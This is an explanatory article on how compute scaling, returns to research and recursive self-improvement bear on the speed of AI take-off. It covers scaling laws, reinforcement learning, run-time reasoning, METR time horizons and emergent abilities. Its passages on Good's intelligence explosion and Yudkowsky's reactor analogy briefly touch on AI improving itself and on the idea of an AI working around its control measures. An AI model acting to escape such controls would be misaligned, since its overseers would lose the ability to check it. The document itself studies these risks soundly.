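# Compute scaling, returns to scale and the speed of AI take-off

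## What scaling and take-off mean

Scaling means making AI systems more capable by using more computer chips, more data and larger models. Take-off is the passage from AI roughly equal to human experts to AI far beyond them. Both subjects concern whether capability will climb steadily, jump or keep accelerating as developers add computing power and research effort, and as AI itself begins to supply some of that effort. The answer affects how much warning anyone would get.

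The question goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", Good imagined a machine far better than even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

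Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. He was wrong about the date. His argument is still in use, but it contains no numbers, and he gave no reason why each machine should improve greatly on the last or why the improvements should not shrink until the process stalls. Recent writers also use "intelligence explosion" in a more modest sense. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define it as an AI-driven acceleration that squeezes years of AI progress into months or less. That could begin well before any machine beats every human at everything.

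### Training a model and running it

A large language model is essentially a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers. The computer takes some text and uses the model to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It then compares this prediction with the actual next token and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further, for instance by having it attempt math or coding problems and reinforcing whatever led to correct answers. A large training run can last three months or more.

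Running the finished model, called inference, uses the same formula with the parameters fixed. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. This loop produces both a chatbot's two-line answer and an AI agent's several hours of programming.

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. As a rule of thumb, inference takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, and training takes about six, because the computer must also work out how to adjust every parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

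The same compute can be used for several purposes. The chips that train a model can also run small experiments to find out which changes would improve the next one, or run copies of a finished model to serve customers or do research. Some chips suit one job better than another, but the big data-centre chips can do all of these, and a developer can move them between jobs as its priorities change.

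In the made-up example, the FLOP used to train the model would also be enough to generate 30 trillion tokens, three times as many as it was trained on. If training took ninety days, the same chips could then generate about 330 billion tokens a day. Chan and colleagues count half a million tokens as one day of a researcher's work, based on how much text models produced on AI research tasks in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, the training chips could do some 670,000 researcher-days of work every day, or fewer in practice, since chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train.

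Chan and colleagues start instead from OpenAI's total inference capacity, on the order of 10¹³ tokens a day, and estimate that it equals the work of about 20 million researchers, to within a factor of ten. This assumes that an expert-level AI would take no more compute to run than today's models. The estimate is also based only on token counts, so 20 million copies might not all find useful work to do. Still, it explains why people worry about what happens as soon as a model becomes good enough at AI research, since the chips to run many copies would already be in place.

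### Measuring capability

Loss is a model's average error at predicting text it did not see in training, so lower is better. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39, and raising that probability to one half lowers the loss to 0.69.

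Benchmarks come closer than loss to measuring what users care about. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme, such as a few hundred science questions, and its result is usually a percentage. Scores near 0% or 100% tell you little about how good a model is. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that bad and extremely bad models both score 0%, while good and extremely good models both score 100%.

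A capability index gets round this by combining many benchmarks into one score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI built from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of it. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

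Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. A statistical fit estimates all three from models' benchmark scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The scale is arbitrary (Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150), so only differences between models are meaningful.

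A benchmark's slope affects how large an improvement looks. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles). When a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, so the same improvement would look like a leap to someone who followed only ARC-AGI.

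The time horizon measures capability in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the time the people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

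Time horizons are easy to misread, and much of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects misunderstandings. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people; the AI is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the AI's chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The tasks are mostly software work with clear success criteria, and the people METR timed were as unfamiliar with them as a new hire would be.

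METR's earlier task set also could not give reliable figures above 16 hours, and models reached that limit. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models still did poorly on some of them. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A model's time horizon on programming tasks is therefore a poor guide to its time horizon on tasks that require research judgement.

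Whether AI progress is "steady" or "accelerating" also depends on the scale used to measure it. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. A model series that gains five points every few months would therefore trace a straight line when plotted by index score and an exponential curve when plotted by time horizon.

### Speed, continuity and onset

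People often conflate three questions about take-off: how fast progress is, whether it is continuous, and how early it starts. A discontinuity here means a jump above the earlier trend. The research group AI Impacts measures the size of a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate happen at once. The scores below are invented.

| Year | Doubling every year | One jump | Doubling, three years later |
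|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 32 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 64 | 11 | 8 |
| 5 | 128 | 17 | 16 |
| 6 | 256 | 18 | 32 |
| 7 | 512 | 19 | 64 |

The doubling series is continuous and very fast. Anyone who had plotted the first three years could have predicted the seventh, but might still have been unprepared for it. The series with one jump is discontinuous because it gains six points in year 5 instead of the one expected from the trend, which adds five extra years of progress at once. Yet the total change is small, and by year 7 the score has little more than doubled. The last column is as steep and smooth as the first and differs only in when the growth starts.

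The older labels, "slow" and "fast" take-off, obscure these distinctions. In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow take-off as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even this would be fast by ordinary standards, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, the economy takes more than two decades to double.

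Christiano used "slow take-off" to mean a smooth one. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon (2024), a writer on the forum LessWrong, admits to having long thought it meant a take-off that needs more calendar time. Raemon weakly expects a smooth take-off to need less calendar time than a sharp one, because mediocre AI would already help to build the next AI and the gains would compound from early on. In a sharp take-off, nobody puts AI to serious work on AI development until near the end. Raemon worried that policymakers would hear "slow" and conclude that they had time, and proposed the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

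Christiano had gone further and written that slow take-off means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a commentary and debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called that phrasing disingenuous. He argued that it holds only if superintelligence becomes reachable on the same date whether take-off is slow or fast, and people who expect a smooth path usually put that date later. Yudkowsky seems right. The speed of take-off does not determine when it starts (see the last column of the table), so someone can consistently expect a fast take-off next year or a slow one next century.

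Yudkowsky also objects that any process has some continuous step if you look closely enough. About an hour before the first self-sustaining nuclear pile, in Chicago in 1942, there was a pile that fell just short of sustaining itself. So a claim that progress will be continuous is informative only if it specifies a quantity, such as loss, task performance or economic output, and a length of time over which people could notice the change and react.

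Tom Davidson's framework for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, measures take-off speed as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily do all of them. Reaching either milestone requires both AI that is capable enough and enough chips to run a copy for every human doing those tasks.

### Returns to compute and returns to research

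In economics, returns to scale measure how much output grows relative to inputs. A bakery that doubles its ovens, flour and staff and gets twice the bread has constant returns. In AI, the phrase refers to two different relationships.

Returns to compute are the gains a single model makes when it is trained with more compute and its design stays the same, such as how far the loss falls or the index rises with ten times more FLOP. Scaling laws are formulas fitted to this relationship. Returns to research effort are the gains in the rate of progress from adding researchers, such as how much faster better methods arrive when the number of researchers, human or artificial, doubles and the chips stay the same.

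Returns to compute can be poor even when returns to software research are good. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute produced the same modest improvement, so that successive improvements cost $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion. Making progress by buying chips would soon become ruinously expensive. But if researchers kept finding methods that needed half the FLOP for the same result, a fixed stock of chips would keep producing better models. These efficiency gains are called software progress. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in software efficiency since some base year.

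The effect of doubling research effort is harder to observe. Chan and colleagues suggest imagining that today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower, in which case AI progress would probably slow dramatically. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that ten times more researchers would speed up progress by as much, because they would duplicate each other's work and compete for the same chips to run experiments.

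Good's argument depends on what happens when research produces a better researcher. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) calls the key quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and introduces it with the example of the Chicago pile, a nuclear reactor. The reaction in the pile depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. It dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Because uranium cannot look for ways around the control rods, Yudkowsky offers the pile only as an illustration and not as an argument by analogy.

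In the pessimistic case, an AI that puts work w into improving itself gets back only the logarithm of w. If w is 1,000, the return is 6.908. Reinvesting that raises the return to 6.915, and the next round leaves the first three decimal places unchanged. Yudkowsky calls this the "intelligence fizzle". AI would speed up growth gradually, as earlier technologies have, if k were slightly above 1, and would lead to Good's explosion if k were far above 1. Economists now use data on research to estimate a similar threshold, which they call r.

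The speed of the pile's reaction depended as much on the time each round took as on k. In Chicago, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. Without those late neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. Rounds of AI research also vary in length. Developers have to wait years for factories to make use of a better chip design, but they can put a better model to work on its successor almost as soon as training ends.

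## Scaling laws and what ten times more compute buys

To find a scaling law, researchers train many small models, record the loss of each and fit a curve through the results. If the curve also holds for bigger models, a developer can estimate how good an expensive model will be before paying to train it.

### Bigger models or more text

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted the laws that persuaded developers to build much larger language models. The researchers, mostly at OpenAI, trained transformers (the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots) with between 768 parameters and 1.5 billion. They used 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Loss followed a power law, so multiplying an input by a given factor always cut the loss by the same percentage. Doubling the parameters cut it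 by about 5%, as long as the model had enough data, and ten times the compute, allocated well, cut it by about 11%. The network's shape had little effect; changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes compute C ≈ 6ND, by the six-FLOP rule of thumb. A developer with a fixed budget must therefore choose between a large model trained on little text and a small one trained on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any extra compute should go into model size. In their fit, the best N grew as C^0.73 and the best D as C^0.27, so with ten times the compute, the best model was 5.4 times larger but trained on only 1.9 times as much text. Developers took this advice: OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, and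 all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that these models were far too big for the amount of text they were trained on. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best split of compute between model size and training tokens in three ways. They trained models of fixed size for different lengths of time, looked for the best model size at each of nine compute budgets, and fitted a formula to all the results. Each method implied that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so a developer with ten times the compute should use roughly three times more of each.

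They tested this by training Chinchilla, which used about the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. Because it was smaller, it also needed much less compute to run.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues planned all their runs to the same length and measured losses partway through, when the learning rate was still high. They therefore underestimated how well a run planned to end at that point would have done.

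Pearce and Song's *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) gave a more mundane explanation. Kaplan and colleagues had left embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers, out of their count of model size. These parameters make up most of a very small model but little of a large one. In a table in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), the smallest model has 5.2 million parameters in total but only 0.33 million on Kaplan's count, and the largest has 902 million and 826 million. Total size therefore grows 174-fold from smallest to largest, while Kaplan's count grows about 2,500-fold. Counting this way makes the best model size appear to rise faster with compute than it does. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reviewed these explanations, altered the original analysis in various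 ways, and found that Chinchilla's advice held up.

### The Chinchilla formula

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. The exponents α and β set how quickly those two terms shrink, and A and B set their size. The second and third terms together are the reducible loss, which more compute can remove.

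| Constant | 2022 fit | 2024 re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |

With the 2022 constants, Gopher's size term is 0.05 and its data term is 0.25, for a total loss of 1.99. Chinchilla's terms are 0.08 and 0.16, for a total of 1.94. Gopher had plenty of parameters, and most of its reducible loss came from being trained on too little text.

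*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated the constants in DeepMind's formula. Without the original data, the team recovered 240 data points from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. The original constants fitted these points badly. They also implied that a model of Chinchilla's scale should see about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had used 20, a figure its other two methods supported. One cause was rounding. The other, which the DeepMind team confirmed, was that the fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected constants give about 20 tokens per parameter, so the error in the published formula doesn't change the practical advice.

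### Ten times the compute

Suppose a developer always splits compute in the best way. Under the formula, N then grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Put these into the size and data terms, and both shrink at the same rate:

reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the exponent is −0.0952/0.62, or about −0.15. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.15, or 0.70, a cut of about 30%. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute. With the re-estimated constants, ten times the compute cuts it by 34%, and halving it takes about 50 times the compute.

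The table applies the 2022 constants to a run with Chinchilla's compute and the best split, then keeps multiplying the compute by ten.

| Compute | Reducible loss | Total loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.240 | 1.930 | |
| 10× | 0.169 | 1.859 | 0.071 |
| 100× | 0.118 | 1.808 | 0.050 |
| 1,000× | 0.083 | 1.773 | 0.035 |
| 10,000× | 0.058 | 1.748 | 0.025 |

Progress here is smooth, since every row removes the same share of the remaining reducible loss. But returns diminish steeply, because that loss keeps shrinking and each step takes ten times more compute than the one before. A unit of compute in the last step yields almost 2,900 times less improvement than a unit in the first. Researchers usually plot reducible loss against compute with both axes logarithmic, which produces a straight line and makes the diminishing returns easy to overlook.

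The philosopher Toby Ord emphasizes this in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay published by the research group Forethought. He points out that, in Kaplan's data, halving the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times more compute, and calls the laws proof of "poor but predictable scaling". Ord's figure of a million is for total loss and comes from a formula with no floor, while the figure of 90 is for reducible loss only. Under Hoffmann's formula, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss, because half of 1.94 is well below the floor, E.

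How much improvement remains therefore depends on E, which nobody can observe directly. The two sets of constants predict similar total losses for Chinchilla, 1.94 and 1.97, but different reducible losses, 0.25 and 0.16. Extrapolation is also risky. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on runs larger than those used to fit it, and the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

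### Reinforcement learning

Chinchilla's formula is about pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning (RL), the later stage that reinforces whatever led to correct answers. The largest public study of how this scales is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. They measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, on 1,000 math problems that they had held back from training. It followed an S-shaped curve:

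pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on RL and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which half the total gain has arrived, and B is the steepness. (A and B here are unrelated to those in the loss formula.) If B is 2, close to the value they fitted in one set of runs, the model has 1% of its total gain at a tenth of C_mid, half at C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid, after which more RL of the same kind adds almost nothing.

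Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. That extrapolates by only a factor of two, while Kaplan's trends covered more than six orders of magnitude. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* also points out that these fits predict the end of a run from its beginning, which is useful for comparing training methods but much less powerful than the laws for pre-training.

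A pass rate has to level off because it can't exceed 100%, so the change in its ceiling is more informative. Doing one calculation at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write longer answers slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling, and a larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Saturation in one run therefore shows that this model has little left to gain from this method and these problems, not that RL in general can't produce further gains.

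Newer results differ on the shape of the curve. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and fitted both an S-curve and a log-linear law, in which each tenfold increase in compute always adds the same number of points. The two fits were almost identical over that range. They then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. A run on math problems stayed on the log-linear line, while a run on math and code flattened out as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for math tests but much less so for coding and planning.

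Microsoft AI (2026) designed the RL for its MAI-Thinking-1 model to give log-linear gains over many thousands of steps, and Meta reported log-linear gains for its Muse Spark model. But the middle of an S-curve also looks log-linear, so these reports don't settle whether the gains eventually level off. In Craftax, a game that researchers use to test RL, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that no single log-linear law described the best use of compute throughout training.

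Cheng and colleagues also found that, on most of their math tests, RL made the model more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Much of the first-attempt gain came from more reliable use of known strategies, at the expense of rarer ones that sometimes worked. On BoxNet, a task that the original model almost always failed, RL raised first-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9% and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

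### Longer reasoning at run time

A developer can also use compute when the model is running, by letting it write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) compares this with RL, using charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models o1 and o3. On AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, 100 times more run-time compute raised o1's accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times the compute, and a later chart for o3 is roughly consistent with this. Ord had to estimate the o1 slopes from axes with the numbers removed, and the RL curves come from one company and one kind of test, so the comparison is a rule of thumb at best.

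Developers pay for run-time compute again with every answer, whereas the cost of training is spread over all users. Ord estimates that the RL for the first reasoning models added about 1% to the cost of training, but that getting the headline results took about 30 times more compute per answer.

Longer reasoning eventually stops helping and can even do harm. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) tested 19 open models and found that accuracy rose with run-time compute and then levelled off, early on easy benchmarks and much later on hard ones. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that models sometimes abandon a correct answer if they keep reasoning. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested five models as agents, which work through a task in many steps. Given more turns, most of the models improved at first and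 then stalled or got worse, partly because the growing record of earlier steps disrupted reasoning that had been correct.

These limits depend on how developers trained the model. *Parcae* (2026) studied small models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly, so more passes use more run-time compute. The gains from extra passes faded at about the number used in training. Developers who want a model to benefit from longer reasoning may therefore have to train it on longer reasoning. Khatri and colleagues did this when they raised the ceiling by allowing longer answers.

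### Has scaling hit a wall?

In late 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, told Reuters that the age of scaling was over. *Is AI progress slowing down?* quotes the remark and argues that it was premature to declare model scaling dead. Sutskever also said that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever", so he was not telling labs to stop buying chips. The idea that scaling has hit a wall has persisted, and in November 2026 *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally* still started from the premise that training-time scaling had plateaued.

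The scaling laws predict smaller and smaller gains, but no point at which the gains end. A developer has to stop when the next gain costs too much or when there isn't enough text to train on.

The supply of text is the more definite limit. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters about 216 trillion. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 new internet data will no longer be enough to sustain even today's pace of progress. Developers have partly worked around this in math and coding, where models generate their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. This works when a computer can check the result quickly. In biology the check may be a slow and expensive experiment, so it is unclear how far the method will spread.

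The argument from cost is about how much anyone will pay for small improvements. The Georgetown research centre CSET gives an example from code generation. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of programs that worked from about 65% to 75%. On the same trend a billion dollars would bring it to about 80%, and a trillion dollars only to 90%. But actual results had already passed those figures, because people found better ways to use existing models. Projections like this assume that everything except compute stays the same, and it never has. (Better software has been a large part of AI progress.)

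Ord thinks the period when RL was cheap to scale up is also ending. When RL was a tiny part of training, a tenfold increase might raise the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025. Ord estimates that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need a million times more RL compute. He gets that figure by multiplying several rough ratios, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but even a thousandfold increase would be very hard to afford.

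The best reply is that small gains in accuracy can be worth a great deal of money. Ord accepts in *The Scaling Paradox* that financial returns might grow much faster than the technical measures do. *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series*, a LessWrong post, argues similarly that logarithmic returns to run-time compute matter less if a single $100,000 query can solve an open research problem that a $100 query cannot. OpenAI has also published figures in which its compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year. Ord doubts that the growth in compute caused the growth in revenue, and suspects that revenue determined how much compute the company could buy.

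Evidence from 2026 suggests that overall progress has not hit a wall. Since GPT-5, time horizons have grown from about two hours to the limit of what METR's earlier task set could measure. This doesn't refute Ord's view, which is more moderate than "wall" suggests. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord expected only a slight slowdown in 2026 and a noticeable one from 2027, and thought time horizons might keep rising partly because developers were spending more compute on each task. Ord was neutral on whether the pre-training laws would keep holding, and allowed that new kinds of scaling might replace old ones as each runs out. Ord guessed that compute scaling would contribute about half as much to progress as it had since 2020.

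That seems reasonable, but it is little more than a guess. Fast progress in 2026 shows that pre-training, RL, longer reasoning and better software together were still producing gains, but not how much of the gain came from ten times more compute in any one of them.

### What loss leaves out

A developer who could forecast loss perfectly would still not know what the model will be able to do. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every collection of text that Hoffmann and colleagues compared, and it did better in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. In conceptual physics it scored 67% to Gopher's 49%. But it scored 32% to Gopher's 37% in college mathematics, and it also did worse in econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Some of these subjects have only about a hundred questions, so chance may explain part of the decline. The two models also produced toxic text at about the same rate,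 despite Chinchilla's lower loss.

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy to predict. In the sentence "37 times 43 is 1,591", only the last number tests arithmetic. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a particular skill, and a model raises the probability it gives the right token in those cases from 1% to 99%. The model is now nearly perfect at that skill, but its average loss has fallen by less than 0.0005.

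## Why abilities can appear suddenly when loss falls smoothly

When a model learns a rare skill, its loss curve stays smooth, but people who need that skill see the ability appear suddenly. Researchers agree that test scores sometimes jump this way, but they disagree about whether the model itself changes suddenly or only its score does.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. As training compute increases, test scores stay at the level of random guessing and then rise sharply. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the rise.

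One of their graphs shows scores on simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several tenfold increases in compute, until the 13-billion-parameter version, trained with about 2 × 10²² FLOP, did much better. Google's LaMDA models followed the same pattern, but their scores began to rise at about 10²³ FLOP.

Another graph shows results on Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models, trained with around 5 × 10²³ FLOP, did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected its basic design was the cause and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. But Google's PaLM beat guessing with the same basic design and about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which showed that the earlier models had lacked scale.

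### All-or-nothing scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most of these jumps come from how the tests are scored. Suppose a test asks for a five-digit number and gives one point for a perfect answer and nothing otherwise. If the model gets each digit right with probability p, and the digits are independent, its average score is p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls linearly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

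They tested this on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they marked only perfect answers as correct, accuracy on the longer answers stayed flat and then rose sharply as the models grew. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, roughly the number of tokens that must be changed to correct an answer, and performance improved smoothly with size. The flat part of the original curve was also misleading, because a test with 100 questions can hardly distinguish an accuracy of 0.1% from zero. When they generated more questions, they found that even the smallest model beat chance.

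Schaeffer and colleagues also reviewed the emergent abilities that other researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of those abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was improving while the score was still near chance. But this finding did not let them predict the scale at which the score would rise sharply.

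The re-scoring shows that the ability to add improved gradually. But an accountant can't use a total with only four of its five digits correct. For anyone who needs the whole answer, the all-or-nothing score is the right measure, and the jump in it reflects a real change in what the model can be used for.

### Long tasks and small errors

The same arithmetic applies to any job with many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p and a single error ruins the job, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round to find the longest task, H, that the model completes with probability s:

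H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 50 steps | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | about 7 steps |
| 95% | 7.7% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 60% | about 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 78% | about 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | about 693 steps |

Going from 90% to 99% looks like a modest gain on a test of single steps, but on the 50-step task it turns almost certain failure into probable success. This jump appears only when the test stays fixed at 50 steps. As the last column shows, each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can manage, so steady cuts in errors produce steady exponential growth in that length.

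To see whether models behave like this, Sinha and colleagues devised a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models, which had between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best was more likely than not to make an error within 15 turns. Larger models kept the total correct for much longer than smaller ones, although accuracy on a single turn had almost no room to improve.

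A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have lasted about 69 turns, so accuracy must have fallen along the way. This is partly because models do worse as the text they are working from gets longer, and partly because earlier mistakes lead to more mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes at turn 100, as if continuing a pattern of bad sums. Larger models were no less prone to this. Models trained to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong.

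Reasoning also increased how many additions a model could do in one go with at least 80% accuracy. Even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not get past six without reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 with it, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula, those results imply an accuracy per step of 99.81% for Gemini and 99.99% for GPT-5, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points would explain an 18-fold difference in the number of additions.

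In real jobs, an agent often has several acceptable next steps and can go back to fix a mistake, and in those cases the formula is too pessimistic. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

### Jumps that smoother scoring does not remove

Scoring can't explain every sudden improvement. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mix of text and compared their loss with their results on 12 sets of tasks. On eight of the sets, performance improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and math word problems in English and Chinese, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, whatever their size.

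The team still found the threshold when it replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the correct option, a measure with no cut-off. In the *Mirage* paper, Schaeffer and colleagues had found that jumps on multiple-choice tasks vanished under the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities. But Du and colleagues point out that a Brier score can improve without the model knowing any more. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on one option at random has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option a probability of a quarter scores 0.75, which is much better (lower is better), even though both models are only guessing.

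Once loss falls below the threshold, scores climb gradually rather than jumping. The figure of 2.2 applies only to this mix of text and this way of dividing it into tokens, so another developer could not use it to predict when its own model will acquire a new ability.

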